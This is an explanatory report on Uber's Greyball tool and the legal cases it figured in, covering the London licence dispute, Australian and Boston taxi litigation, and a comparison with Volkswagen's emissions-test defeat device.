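Uber's London company applied to renew its five-year license on February 28, 2017, three days before the New York Times article. In May the regulator, Transport for London, granted it only a four-month license. The regulator considered Uber fit and proper on the information it then had, but its lawyers later wrote that some matters remained unresolved, in particular Greyball and conflicting statements about how Uber accepted bookings.

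The refusal came on September 22. Uber London's lawyers sorted the regulator's reasons into three groups:

- Uber had misled the regulator in 2014 about how it accepted bookings, and had given the High Court inaccurate information on the same subject.
- It had not been open enough about Greyball.
- It had shown a lack of corporate responsibility on matters that could affect public safety, including its reporting of alleged crimes to the police and its use of an online doctor for drivers' medical certificates.

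The regulator's own barristers described the Greyball charge more severely. According to Brick Court Chambers' *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018), the regulator relied on Uber's use of the tool to evade enforcement in places for which directors of the London company were also responsible. The two descriptions overlap, but the regulator needed different evidence for each. It could show from its own letters that Uber had answered poorly, but it depended on press reports and whatever Uber and its lawyers chose to disclose to show what Uber had done in other countries.

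Uber at first accused the regulator of having "caved in" to special interests, and collected almost a million signatures for a campaign to restore its license. The law let it keep operating while it appealed. By the hearing, Uber had dropped the accusation and conceded that the refusal to license it was "justified".

### What Uber told the regulator, and when

The court papers include three kinds of material that deserve different weight. Witness statements are sworn evidence, although a witness may be repeating what colleagues said. Concessions in a skeleton argument are more believable because they go against the interest of the side making them. The rest of a skeleton argument is advocacy and adds no evidence beyond what it cites.

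Thomas Elvidge, Uber's general manager for the UK and Ireland, was its main witness on Greyball. In *First Witness Statement of Thomas Elvidge* (2018), he set out what the regulator had learned from Uber and from Jenner & Block, the law firm investigating for Uber's parent company.

| Date in 2017 | What Uber or its law firm told the regulator |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Uber is confident that it never used Greyball to evade officials in the UK |
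| May 18 | A preliminary analysis suggests nothing untoward in London |
| June 30 | The law firm has found no evidence of evasion in London |
| August 4 | Some senior people in the London business, not named, were party to messages about possible misuse abroad |
| August 17 | The law firm supplies a key to the people it has identified only by letters |
| August 27 | Jo Bertram, who ran Uber in northern Europe, was party to some of those messages in 2015 |
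| November 1 | Uber hands over Bertram's emails and a list of the tags found in the UK |

The regulator wrote to Uber on March 17, before Uber had contacted it about the Times article, and asked how far the company had used Greyball in London and elsewhere. Bertram replied with an assurance about the UK. She had discussed greyballing in other countries less than two years earlier, but the regulator did not learn until August that senior London managers had been involved in such discussions. Elvidge conceded that Uber's March letter could have gone further and that the company should have been "more proactive, open and transparent".

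He gave a fuller explanation in *Third Witness Statement of Thomas Elvidge* (2018), sworn that April. He said Uber's global legal team had helped manage the issue, and its worries about waiving legal privilege and about restrictions connected with the Justice Department's inquiry led to more caution than the London company wanted. This explains the later letters better than the first, which Bertram sent five weeks before the Portland audit disclosed the federal inquiry. Elvidge also called the inquiry "on-going", so it was apparently still open when he made the statement.

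### Bertram's emails

The emails were in four threads from 2015 about markets outside the UK and Ireland. According to Jenner & Block, Uber staff there were worried about unlicensed UberPop drivers, whom competitors seemed to be trying to entrap or local police seemed to be treating improperly. Greyballing was one of the solutions they considered.

In one thread, a colleague reported that police were stopping drivers. Bertram replied that if officers were finding the cars through the app, he "would definitely be more aggressive on closing down the view and/or greyballing."

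Jenner & Block told the regulator that Bertram had known colleagues were considering uses of Greyball that could impede enforcement. It also said she had not tagged anyone or told others to, did not know what came of the discussions, and had not authorized such use as far as its investigation could find. Helen Chapman, the regulator's interim licensing director, thought the only reasonable reading of two of the emails was that Bertram approved of greyballing the police. Elvidge agreed "on the face of the words used".

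That concession is the most important thing the case revealed about Greyball. Uber's own witness, who had read the emails, acknowledged that a senior manager had been willing to use the tool against police. The concession does not show that anyone then greyballed an officer.

Elvidge tried to reconcile his reading with the law firm's by suggesting that Uber may have had established ways of handling such situations, in which case nobody was asking Bertram for permission. One of the emails had an attachment entitled "Tactic: How to handle when regulators target drivers". Elvidge understood that two employees in Italy had produced it. Uber kept it on its intranet, but he had never seen it before the investigation.

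This explanation helps Bertram but hurts Uber. If managers could greyball officials without asking anyone, the practice was more settled than a few discussions among worried staff would suggest. The attachment also somewhat supports the Times's report of a playbook, though it may be a different document. It shows that staff in Italy were writing advice on dealing with regulators, but it doesn't show that they greyballed any.

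### Whether Uber considered it in London

Elvidge swore that he had known of Greyball only as a tool for purposes such as testing products and running promotions. He said that from the time he joined until the Times article appeared, he had never heard anyone suggest using it to obstruct regulators. His testimony is direct evidence only of what he saw. He joined in September 2014, more than two years after Uber got its London license, and spent his first year managing Leeds and Newcastle.

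The law firm's conclusion is broader, and the regulator did not dispute it. But when the firm reported on London in June 2017, it had not interviewed two London employees who had been copied in on emails about other countries. It interviewed them only in November, after the regulator had refused the license. Uber London's lawyers argued that Greyball "has never been misused in the United Kingdom", relying on Elvidge and the law firm.

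There is still good reason to believe it. Uber used licensed drivers in London from the start because, as Elvidge acknowledged, using unlicensed ones would have been illegal. An inspector who ordered a car there would normally have met a licensed driver in a licensed vehicle, so Uber had much less to hide in London than in Portland in 2014 or in the European cities where it ran UberPop.

Elvidge's account of how Greyball began is less persuasive. He wrote that Uber first developed it to make legitimate changes to the app for certain users without affecting what others saw. He gave no source for this, and insiders had told reporters that it began as a way to protect drivers or block scammers.

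### The controls Uber adopted

On April 7, 2017, Uber banned employees from thwarting government enforcement or oversight by using account tags to change which cars a person saw, or by any similar technique. The ban was broader than Uber's public promise that March. Uber also changed its systems to prompt anyone applying such a tag to get approval from a manager and the legal department. Employees who broke the rule could lose their jobs.

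The approval step would have stopped a local manager from acting alone. But Uber's lawyers had reportedly approved Greyball itself, so the safeguard depended on their judgment. A year later, Elvidge wrote that Uber had switched Greyball off altogether and was removing the old tags, which he expected to take a few more weeks. He was relying on colleagues at the parent company and did not claim to have checked this himself.

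Uber also dealt with the conflict that had slowed its answers in 2017. A February 2018 agreement required the parent company to tell the London company promptly about anything that might affect its license, and allowed the London board to go to the regulator without the parent's consent.

The regulator had also asked whether Uber had reported the possible misuse of Greyball to the authorities in other countries. In February 2018 Uber said it would notify the police in three jurisdictions that week and make any appropriate report in a fourth after an outside investigation there finished. Elvidge swore in April that Uber had taken these steps. He did not name the four jurisdictions or describe how the police responded.

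### The ruling of June 2018

Emma Arbuthnot, the chief magistrate, heard the appeal as a fresh application. She had to decide whether the refusal was wrong on the evidence now before her, even if the regulator had been right to refuse at the time. Uber could therefore admit that it had deserved to lose its license and still argue that it had changed enough to get it back. The regulator no longer opposed a license but tested Uber's evidence, according to Local Government Lawyer's *London cabbies fail in High Court challenge to grant of 15-month licence*.

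On June 26, 2018, Arbuthnot granted a license for 15 months. Uber had asked for 18, and the usual term was five years. She attached strict conditions that the two sides had agreed on beforehand. She also ordered Uber to pay all of the regulator's costs, about £425,000.

Brick Court Chambers reports that the magistrate noted how serious Uber's past misconduct was, but concluded that the changes since September 2017 justified a short license. The chambers' summary includes no separate finding on Greyball. Little about it was still in dispute, because Uber had conceded that it answered the regulator badly and the regulator accepted that Uber had not misused the tool in London. On Greyball, the agreed issues mainly concerned what Uber had told its regulator, so the license is weak evidence about what Uber did with the tool in other countries.

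Greyball probably mattered less in the case than the other failings. The licensing law exists chiefly to protect the public, and the complaints about crime reports and medical checks concerned the safety of London passengers. The false information about bookings concerned Uber's London operations and had reached the High Court. No London rider or inspector is known to have seen a false map. Greyball's clearest effect was on the company's leadership. Bertram gave up her London directorship in August 2017 and soon announced that she was leaving Uber. Elvidge wrote that Uber had needed new leadership in London partly because of her exposure to such conduct abroad.

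Two taxi groups challenged the ruling, arguing that Arbuthnot had never found Uber fit and proper and that an alleged link made her biased. The High Court rejected their case on February 26, 2019, as Cornerstone Barristers' *Challenge to Uber's London licence fails* (2019) recounts. The regulator refused Uber a license again that November, which led to the second appeal described in Westminster Magistrates' Court's *Reasons* (2020).

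### The taxi drivers' claim

In 2024 London black-cab drivers sued Uber for damages. Their solicitors, Mishcon de Reya, put their number at about 13,300. A man who had taken over the claims of two failed minicab businesses sued alongside them. The claimants alleged that Uber conspired to harm them by unlawful means between 2012 and March 2018, and that it would never have obtained a London license without those means. Uber denied the allegations.

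The case appears to rest on the booking process. Birt (2026), in *White & Ors v Uber London Ltd & Ors*, a High Court ruling of June 12, 2026, on which documents the claimants had to disclose, describes allegations that Uber fraudulently misrepresented its operating system. PHTM's *High Court allows 13,000 London black cab drivers' £340m claim against Uber* (2025) likewise describes a claim that Uber misrepresented its business model to the regulator. Neither account mentions Greyball, which would have fitted the claim poorly, since Uber cannot have used it to win its London license if it never used it to deceive officials there.

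The drivers could draw on Uber's admissions in the license case. Elvidge had accepted that some of the company's letters about bookings were "simply wrong", though he had seen nothing to suggest that anyone had misled the regulator on purpose. But the drivers had sued after the ordinary six-year limit. When a defendant has committed fraud or deliberately concealed the facts, English law can start the six years from when the claimant discovers this or could have done so with reasonable diligence. The drivers said they could not have discovered the fraud before Arbuthnot's judgment of June 26, 2018. The evidence in the appeal, including Elvidge's statements, had become public only the day before.

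Uber replied that the drivers had known enough earlier, or could have found out, and pointed to seven documents that were already public. It also learned that in December 2017, six months before the ruling, a litigation funder had hired Mishcon de Reya to look into a possible claim. Birt held that what the funder and the solicitors had found was likely to be relevant, although an individual cab driver might not have been able to find out as much.

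The court first considered whether the drivers had sued in time, and Uber won on that question on October 19, 2026. Koopman (2026), in *Uber beats London cabbies in £340m court battle*, reports that the judge found the drivers had waited too long. Law360's *Uber Defeats £340M Claim From UK Cab Drivers* also gives £340 million, for the drivers and the minicab businesses together, while Claims Journal's *Uber Wins Bid to Dismiss £250 Million Black Cab Driver Suit* (2026) puts the claim at £250 million. The trial dealt only with the time limit, so the court did not decide whether Uber had deliberately misled the regulator about its bookings.

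## What civil suits in Australia and Boston added

Taxi drivers in Australia and taxi owners in Boston sued Uber before London's cab drivers did, and both cases brought internal Uber messages before a judge. In Australia, a judge ruled that Uber could not use lawyer-client privilege to withhold legal advice on matters such as greyballing. In Boston, a judge held a seven-day trial about UberX and found Uber not liable in a ruling that did not discuss Greyball.

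### The Australian taxi drivers' claim

Nicos Andrianakis, a taxi driver in the state of Victoria, sued two Australian and five foreign Uber companies in May 2019, according to the Supreme Court of Victoria's *Summary of Judgment, Nicos Andrianakis v Uber Technologies Inc (No 1)* (2019). He brought the class action on behalf of taxi and hire-car drivers, operators and license holders in Victoria, New South Wales, Queensland and Western Australia. They said that UberX had cut their incomes and the value of their licenses. Taxi Apps, the company behind the taxi-booking app GoCatch, brought a separate suit with similar allegations, and the court managed the cases together.

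Both suits alleged conspiracy by unlawful means. To win, a plaintiff must prove that two or more parties agreed to do something unlawful, that they meant to injure the plaintiff, and that their unlawful acts caused the loss. The taxi drivers said the Uber companies had agreed to launch UberX with unlicensed drivers in order to harm the licensed trade. Each unlicensed ride was an offense by the driver, and the plaintiffs argued that Uber was complicit because it knew of the offenses and helped drivers commit them. Uber denied this.

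On this theory, the unlawful acts were the unlicensed rides. Greyball mattered as evidence that Uber knew the rides were illegal and helped drivers avoid getting caught. Taxi Apps alleged that Uber had used greyballing to impede Australian regulators as part of its VTOS program, and Uber denied that too.

The taxi drivers alleged that Uber had used both greyballing and "blackout geofences", which its staff had also proposed for Danish police stations. They said the geofences in Australia covered places such as enforcement officers' workplaces. They cited two internal documents on greyballing and a dozen on blackout geofences. Blocking whole areas may have been the more common method in Australia, or employees may have written about it more.

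### When legal advice loses its protection

By August 2021 Uber had given the plaintiffs about 70,000 documents. It listed about 12,400 more that it wanted to withhold, in whole or in part, as privileged, according to the taxi drivers' law firm, Maurice Blackburn.

Lawyer-client privilege lets people consult a lawyer without fear that an opponent will later read what they said. In Victoria, it covers confidential communications whose dominant purpose is to get legal advice or deal with a lawsuit, but not those made "in furtherance of" a fraud or an offense. If a company asks whether a plan is legal, or how to defend itself over something it has already done, the advice normally stays private. The advice is not protected if the company wants it to help commit an offense or keep a continuing scheme hidden.

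A barrister for Taxi Apps compared Uber to a burglar who asks a lawyer whether the police could use his phone's location to place him at a house. The barrister said that, under Uber's argument, the conversation would stay private as long as the burglar did not say which house he planned to rob or when.

Uber argued that the plaintiffs had to connect each document to a particular offense, and that the launch of UberX was too remote from any one driver's ride. It also said it had not concluded before the launch that the service was unlawful. It described some of the messages as ordinary exchanges between a client and its lawyers when a regulator might take action.

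### The ruling of April 2022

The plaintiffs won on the main point. Matthews (2022), in *Andrianakis v Uber Technologies Inc & Ors*, found that the way Uber had launched and run the service made offenses a certainty, "not a theoretical possibility". She held that the exception covered legal advice on launching with unlicensed drivers, on "avoiding enforcement activity or detection", and on dealing with drivers' fines. She reasoned that a client who wants advice on avoiding enforcement is asking "how can I avoid being caught", not whether its conduct is legal, and gave greyballing and geo-blocking as examples.

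Matthews needed only reasonable grounds for finding that somebody had committed the offenses and that the advice had helped. She was not deciding whether Uber was liable. Reasonable grounds require some evidence "to give colour to the charge", not just an accusation, but the standard is lower than the balance of probabilities that a civil plaintiff must meet at trial. She acknowledged that a trial might lead to a different conclusion about when Uber had known that UberX was unlawful.

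The offenses were the unlicensed rides, and greyballing was relevant because it helped them continue. Matthews did not hold that greyballing an inspector was itself an offense. American prosecutors had needed a law that covered deceiving a city inspector, but she could apply the exception without one.

### What the internal documents showed

The ruling names two internal papers, "Global V-TOS Program" and "Hack the Police", which the taxi drivers said recorded strategies for hiding from or deceiving regulators. Matthews did not quote from either paper. A title is weak evidence of a document's contents, but "Hack the Police" would be an unlikely title for a paper about protecting drivers from violent competitors.

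Other messages leave little doubt that some managers were willing to mislead Australian regulators. In March 2014 Jordan Condo, who worked on Uber's Asia-Pacific expansion, wrote that the idea was to launch UberX in Victoria "disguised as carpooling for a month". He later called the carpooling plan "only a ploy in meeting with regulators". Uber dropped the plan when the regulator didn't believe it. Before the launch in Perth, the Western Australian transport minister reminded Uber of the licensing rules. He was "not condoning us breaking it, which we will do when we launch X," according to an internal message.

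The taxi drivers also calculated that enforcement in Australia had cost Uber at least A$4.29 million in fines and related fees over three years. Matthews found that Uber paid the fines through outside law firms partly to hide its involvement from the authorities.

To settle the dispute over the withheld documents, the plaintiffs chose a sample of 100, and the judge, Matthews, ruled on the 74 still contested. By Maurice Blackburn's count, she rejected Uber's privilege claims over 48 of them. One of the 48 was a set of messages that included emails from May 19, 2014, weeks after UberX began in Sydney and Melbourne. After reading them, Matthews wrote that they concerned avoiding enforcement or detection, but she did not say how.

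According to Taxi Apps, six of the sample documents were about greyballing. Uber kept five private because they had too little connection with its Australian business. Matthews accepted that all five were for the purpose of legal advice. If Taxi Apps was right about their subject, Uber's lawyers were advising on Greyball for other countries, which would fit the New York Times report that the legal team had approved it. But the ruling does not reveal what the lawyers advised, and they may have warned against it.

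The sixth document was a chain of emails from March 4 and 5, 2017, the weekend after the Times revealed Greyball. Matthews rejected Uber's claim to withhold it. She found that it had enough connection with Australia and dated from a period when the Victorian claim was still running, so it could be seen as "helping forward" the offenses. Her finding suggests that the emails did more than discuss bad publicity, though they may have been about how to respond to the article. It is the best sign in the ruling that greyballing still mattered to Uber's Australian business in 2017, but it does not show that Uber was tagging any Australian official at the time.

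Uber objected that Taxi Apps had described some internal documents, including ones on greyballing, in a lawyer's summary without producing them. The objection was reasonable, but Matthews also had a bundle of Uber's own documents and inspected the disputed ones herself. The public has only her short descriptions of them.

### The appeal

Uber appealed, and Justice John Dixon ruled against it on October 28, 2022. According to Maurice Blackburn, he held that when misconduct is systematic, a document only has to advance the misconduct in general, so the plaintiffs did not have to identify a particular offense that the document had helped someone commit. He also confirmed that privilege does not protect legal advice sought to conceal continuing misconduct.

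The appeal left Uber worse off. Matthews had applied the exception only from the dates by which she believed Uber knew that UberX would be illegal and clearly intended to launch it anyway. These were January 23, 2014 in Victoria and April 14, 2014 in the other three states. Dixon moved the dates earlier, reasoning that the plaintiffs had to show that Uber clearly intended to launch, but not that it had made a final decision. This gave the plaintiffs access to more of Uber's planning documents. The additional documents probably contained little about Greyball, since employees dated the wider VTOS program only as far back as 2014.

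Uber had also told Dixon that Matthews's ruling was too general to apply to the thousands of remaining documents. Dixon disagreed, and said that if Uber could not apply it, he was inclined to have somebody independent assess the documents.

### The settlement

Uber settled the class action on March 17, 2024, the night before the trial was due to start, agreeing to pay A$271.8 million without admitting liability, according to the Supreme Court of Victoria's *Summary of judgment in the matter of Andrianakis v Uber Technologies Inc* (2024). The court approved the settlement on December 2, 2024. In *Andrianakis v Uber Technologies Inc and Others (Settlement Approval)*, Matthews (2024) had to decide whether its terms were fair and reasonable, not whether the allegations were true.

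About A$81.5 million went to the company that had funded the lawsuit and A$38.7 million to Maurice Blackburn. That left about A$151 million for roughly 8,800 people, before distribution costs. By July 2025 the time for an appeal had run out and the settlement was final, according to Ta Nea's *Taxi drivers win $271.8 million settlement in landmark Uber case* (2025).

Because the case settled, the court did not decide whether Uber had greyballed any Australian inspector, how many accounts it had tagged, or who had approved the tags. The size of the payment doesn't establish any of this either. The plaintiffs wanted compensation for lost income and reduced license values, and Uber could have owed them a great deal even if it had never used Greyball in Australia. It also stood to lose so much that it could have had good reason to settle even if it expected to win.

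### The Australian case that did go to trial

Taxi Apps did not settle. Its trial began two weeks after the class action ended, McGuirk reports in *Failed Australian rideshare app accuses Uber of illegally operating service to gain an unfair advantage*. Justice Lisa Nichols dismissed the claim on August 25, 2025, despite Uber's admission about unlicensed drivers.

The main obstacle was the legal meaning of "unlawful means". Robinson Gill explains that breaking a statute counts as unlawful means only if Parliament intended people to have remedies beyond those in the statute. Parliament may have intended this if, for example, it passed the law to protect a particular group. Nichols decided that the licensing laws were meant to benefit the public, so a competitor could not use breaches of them to prove a conspiracy.

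Lawyers disagree about what she found on intention. Robinson Gill, which gives the more detailed account, reports that Taxi Apps proved Uber intended to harm it in New South Wales but not in the other three states. Banco Chambers, whose barristers represented the winning side, says only in a short notice that Taxi Apps failed to establish the necessary intention.

The taxi drivers relied on very similar offenses, so Nichols's reasoning might have defeated their claim too. They had a somewhat better argument, because another judge in their case had said that the licensing rules arguably gave license holders a form of market protection. But they might well have received nothing if they had gone to trial.

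None of these accounts of the judgment mentions Greyball. The closest is a highly critical commentary by QLD Business Property Lawyers, which says Uber companies ran an unlawful service "while attempting to evade detection" and quotes the court as calling the misconduct "pervasive and systemic". Insurance News also quoted Nichols as calling some of Uber's conduct "wrong and unconscionable", but that criticism concerned Uber's use of a confidential list of GoCatch drivers to recruit them, not its treatment of inspectors.

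### Boston's taxi owners

The plaintiffs at the Boston trial were 34 companies, all owned by one family, that together held 362 taxi medallions. They sued under Chapter 93A, a Massachusetts law against unfair business practices. A business that sues another for unfairness under this law must prove what Gorton, the federal judge, called an "extreme or egregious business wrong", so it was not enough for the companies to show that Uber had broken the taxi rules.

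Gorton decided that Uber's conduct fell short of this, largely because officials had tolerated it. The mayor's chief of staff had reportedly told Uber to "just launch" in 2013. The next mayor said on the radio in May 2014 that neither the city nor its police had jurisdiction over Uber. In January 2015 the city told a court that it had not enforced its taxi rules against companies like Uber.

The police were less welcoming. In April 2014, state police officers at the airport told Uber they would keep writing tickets until the law changed. That December, two officers from Boston's taxi unit told the city council that Uber was flouting the law. At the peak in 2014, tickets from the city and state police totaled between $500 and $20,000 a week.

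Uber drivers received 497 tickets between June 2013 and August 2016, 277 of them under Boston's ordinance. Most of the 497 dated from May to December 2014. Police issued only 46 tickets under the ordinance in 2015 and three in 2016. Gorton compared the total with some 29 million Uber trips (about one ticket for every 58,000 trips) and called this "a relatively insignificant violation" of the taxi rules.

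That ratio is a poor measure of how often drivers broke the rules, because it counts only the drivers whom officers caught and chose to ticket. Boston's taxi unit had about 12 officers, and usually only two were on the street during a shift. If Uber had also greyballed them, officers would have written even fewer tickets. The Times listed Boston among the places where Uber had used its methods to evade the authorities, but gave no details. The fall in tickets after 2014 could equally reflect the city's growing acceptance of Uber, so the figures are not evidence for or against Uber's use of Greyball there.

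Gorton also rejected any claim based on deception. He noted that the owners had not raised it at summary judgment, when a judge decides whether a case needs a trial, and had offered too little evidence at trial. He did not say what deception they meant, so this was not a finding that Uber had been honest with inspectors. By then, the owners had known about the Times article for more than two years. They may have found no proof that Uber used Greyball in Boston, or their lawyers may have thought that deceiving the police would do little to show that Uber had treated a competitor unfairly.

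A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2021, finding that Uber's conduct during a period of regulatory uncertainty had not broken competition laws, according to Justia's summary, *Anoush Cab, Inc. v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2021). The summary does not mention Greyball.

### Why the two courts saw Uber so differently

Gorton and Matthews were judging the same company over many of the same years, but they had different questions to answer.

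| | Boston judgment, 2019 | Australian privilege ruling, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did Uber compete unfairly with taxi owners? | Did Uber seek legal advice that helped its drivers commit offenses? |
| Stage and standard | After a trial, on the balance of probabilities | Before a trial, on reasonable grounds |
| Officials' attitude | City leaders mostly tolerated UberX, while police wrote tickets | Regulators enforced the licensing laws, with fines and some prosecutions |
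| Greyball | Not discussed in the findings on liability | Advice on greyballing given as an example of what privilege did not protect |

Matthews's ruling is more useful than Gorton's findings for understanding Greyball, because she read internal documents and discussed Greyball by name, while Gorton's findings do not cover it. Her ruling used a lower standard of proof, however, and Gorton's findings came after witnesses had testified and faced questions, which generally makes findings more reliable than those made before a trial.

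The Boston judgment seems to conflict with the Times on one point. Gorton considered Uber's efforts to clarify the rules with the city "sufficiently transparent", while the Times reported that Uber had evaded the authorities there. These accounts could both be true if Uber was open with the mayor's office, which was friendly, but hid its cars from the officers who were writing tickets.

Neither case produced a public count of tagged accounts like the one Uber gave Portland. The Australian plaintiffs may have seen enough documents to estimate the number, but the class action settled before they could present that evidence at trial.

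## Recognizing the inspector and recognizing the test: Greyball and Volkswagen compared

On March 10, 2017, a week after The New York Times revealed Greyball, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to crimes connected to cheating on American emissions tests. The carmaker had sold diesel cars whose software kept pollution low during the official laboratory test and let it rise on the road. Both companies used software to mislead officials. Greyball changed what the app showed depending on who was using it, which can be called inspector recognition. Volkswagen's software instead relied on what can be called test recognition, because it responded to whether the driving matched a laboratory test, whoever ran it.

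*Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) describes an outside audit as sending a request x to an algorithm A and recording the answer A(x), as a regular user would. To state the difference between Greyball and Volkswagen exactly, the formula must also include the person asking, u, and the surrounding conditions, c, so the answer becomes A(x, u, c).

Greyball responded to who the user was. If an inspector and a shopkeeper requested the same ride from the same corner, only the shopkeeper would get a car. Volkswagen's software responded to the conditions in which the car was driven, so the same car with the same technician at the wheel had clean exhaust in the laboratory but not on the road.

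### How Volkswagen's software recognized a test

American regulators test a car on a dynamometer, a machine that holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds, which in the main city test covers 11.04 miles in 1,877 seconds, or about 31 minutes. *How They Did It*, a 2017 analysis of the engine software by Contag, Li and colleagues, found that the software compared the distance driven with the time elapsed. For each of several known tests, it stored an upper and a lower limit on distance at every moment. A car on a highway at 60 miles an hour would cover 11.04 miles in about 11 minutes, so it would soon exceed the upper limit for the city test. Once the car had broken the limits for every stored test, the software switched to road mode, changing settings such as fuel injection and the amount of recirculated exhaust gas. Later versions also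 checked the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer, and ruled out some of the tests if it was held more than 20 degrees off center for about a second. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

### The two schemes side by side

| | Greyball | Volkswagen's software |
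|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Personal data, such as payment cards and phone details | Physical conditions, such as time, distance and steering angle |
| Where the decision happened | Uber's staff and servers | Code in each car's engine computer |
| Typical error | Refusing an ordinary rider | Mistaking normal driving for a test |
| What the examiner saw | No service | A false pass |
| Harm hidden | Rides with drivers who had no permits | Illegal levels of nitrogen oxides |
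| Examiner's remedy | Another identity | Other conditions |
| Law | General laws that fit poorly, and no express ban in Portland until April 2015 | A specific federal ban, as well as laws on fraud and obstruction |

Volkswagen's software had to recognize only the emissions test, not the people who ran it. Regulators had published the test procedure so that any laboratory could repeat it fairly, which also let Volkswagen's engineers prepare for it long before a particular car was tested. Uber had to identify each inspector from personal data and start again whenever a city sent somebody new.

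Volkswagen's code was in the cars, where outsiders could examine it. Contag and colleagues gathered 926 copies of engine software, including official updates from a Volkswagen website for repair shops, and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. A defeat device is, roughly, a feature that weakens a vehicle's emission controls in normal driving. They concluded that Bosch, which made the engine computer, wrote the code and that the carmakers set the values that adapted it to each model. Outsiders could not study Greyball this way because Uber kept the tags on its own servers. Portland needed a subpoena to get Uber's records and then withheld them from the public.

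The code's purpose was not obvious even to someone reading it. Bosch's documents called the check for a test an "acoustic condition". In a May 2006 email, a Volkswagen engineer more bluntly described the function as pure cycle-beating, meaning cheating on the test's driving cycle, and warned colleagues not to use it in that form. The email appears in the statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed to with the U.S. Department of Justice as part of its guilty plea.

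Uber and Volkswagen both had reason to prefer false alarms to missed detections. Uber lost less by refusing an ordinary rider than by missing an inspector. Volkswagen could lose permission to sell a model that failed a test, so the software that Contag and colleagues analyzed defaulted to test mode until the driving ruled out a test. But false alarms affected the companies' customers very differently. A rider mistaken for an inspector could be stranded, while a Volkswagen owner whose car stayed in test mode was driving the clean car that the company had advertised.

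The mistakes caused trouble for Volkswagen too. Around 2012, hardware in some cars began to fail, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They decided to start the cars in road mode and have the software switch when it recognized a test. They also activated the steering check to make detection more reliable. A supervisor approved the steering check in about April 2013. Volkswagen later added it to cars that customers already owned, and told customers and regulators only that the update was an improvement.

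Starting in road mode carried the opposite risk, that the software would mistake a test for ordinary driving. Contag and colleagues describe the reverse design. Volkswagen may have used different versions in different cars, or the two accounts may describe different parts of the process.

An officer whom Uber refused might at least become suspicious, as Portland's officers did. An emissions laboratory testing a Volkswagen, however, got a full set of measurements that made the car look clean, and the EPA issued certificates based on Volkswagen's applications. I expect any examiner would find a false pass harder to question than a refusal, because it looks like a completed inspection. Volkswagen sold the cars from model year 2009, and the EPA did not publicly accuse the company until September 2015.

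Unlike a refused Uber ride, Volkswagen's deception produced a discrepancy that testers could measure. In about March 2014, Volkswagen employees learned of a West Virginia University study that had tested three vehicles on the road. Two of them, both Volkswagen diesels, had emissions up to about 40 times the laboratory limit. Regulators pressed Volkswagen to explain why the road results did not match the laboratory results for the same models. The company spent more than a year giving them false explanations and supposed fixes.

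The harms are also hard to compare. Volkswagen hid measurable pollution that affected even people who had never bought one of its cars. Many of the drivers without permits whom Uber hid may have been safe, but Greyball kept Portland from finding out which ones were not.

Any technician who ran the standard test would have got the same clean result, so exposing Volkswagen required testing under other conditions. An officer whose Uber account had been tagged needed another identity, since moving across town would not have helped. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the West Virginia study, later offered a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes through vehicle tests, summarized in its *VW defeat devices*.

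### Why emissions law could define a defeat device

A carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a model in the United States. In its application, it must describe and justify every design element that senses something, such as temperature or speed, and changes how the emission controls work. Such an element is a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. The main exceptions are for conditions that the official test substantially includes, for protecting the vehicle from damage or accidents, and for starting the engine.

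This definition does not require intent to cheat. From 1991 to 1995, according to Contag and colleagues, General Motors programmed some Cadillacs to burn a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, to keep the engines from stalling. The cars then exceeded the limit for carbon monoxide, but the official test was run with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

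The definition can also cover software that does not recognize a laboratory in the ordinary sense. Contag and colleagues found that the Fiat 500X cleaned its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, roughly the length of a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. A timer might make that statement literally true, but the researchers still considered it a defeat device. An older federal rule for engines, *Defeat devices* in the Code of Federal Regulations, was closer to the everyday idea of recognition because it covered anything that "senses operation outside normal emission test conditions" and then weakens the controls.

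Regulators do not have to rely on the standard test. While Volkswagen was selling the cars, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2013) let the EPA test vehicles with other driving cycles and conditions. Under the July 2026 text of the rule for heavy vehicles, eCFR's *Prohibition of defeat devices*, a manufacturer under investigation must show that its design does not weaken the emission controls in normal use, unless an exception applies. It must also explain its computer algorithms. A rule for cars, reproduced by J. J. Keller Compliance Network, likewise requires the manufacturer to show, to the EPA's satisfaction, that its design does not weaken the controls.

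Cities had almost none of this when they dealt with Greyball. Inspectors had no standard ride request to make and no figure for how many requests should succeed. Uber did not have to submit its app for approval or list the features that could change what a rider saw. In Portland in December 2014, Uber had no permit that the city could threaten to revoke.

A city could require a company to give an inspector the same service as any other rider at the same place and time. Portland took a simpler approach in April 2015 and banned companies from blocking officials. To enforce such a ban, the city would have to show that the company knew or suspected whom it was refusing. Under the emissions rule, by contrast, the EPA can start from the car's performance and require the manufacturer to explain it.

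The duty to disclose also made Volkswagen easier to prosecute. Its employees had to describe the emission controls to the EPA, and they left out the software that made the cars pass. In November 2006, a supervisor who had heard objections to the software told staff to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* lists the three felonies to which the company pleaded guilty: conspiracy, obstruction of justice, and importing goods by means of false statements. The conspiracy count included defrauding the United States, which did not fit Greyball because the inspectors worked for cities.

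Enforcement has since weakened, at least for some offenders. In January 2026 the Justice Department said it would stop criminally prosecuting people and companies that sell devices for bypassing pollution controls, according to E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’*. The department may still seek civil penalties.

### Uber's geofence around Apple

Another Uber case does not fit clearly into either category. In April 2017 The New York Times reported that Uber had been "fingerprinting" iPhones, which let it recognize a phone even after the owner had deleted the app. Apple's rules prohibited this. To keep Apple's reviewers from noticing, Uber reportedly drew a geofence around Apple's headquarters and hid the practice from people inside it.

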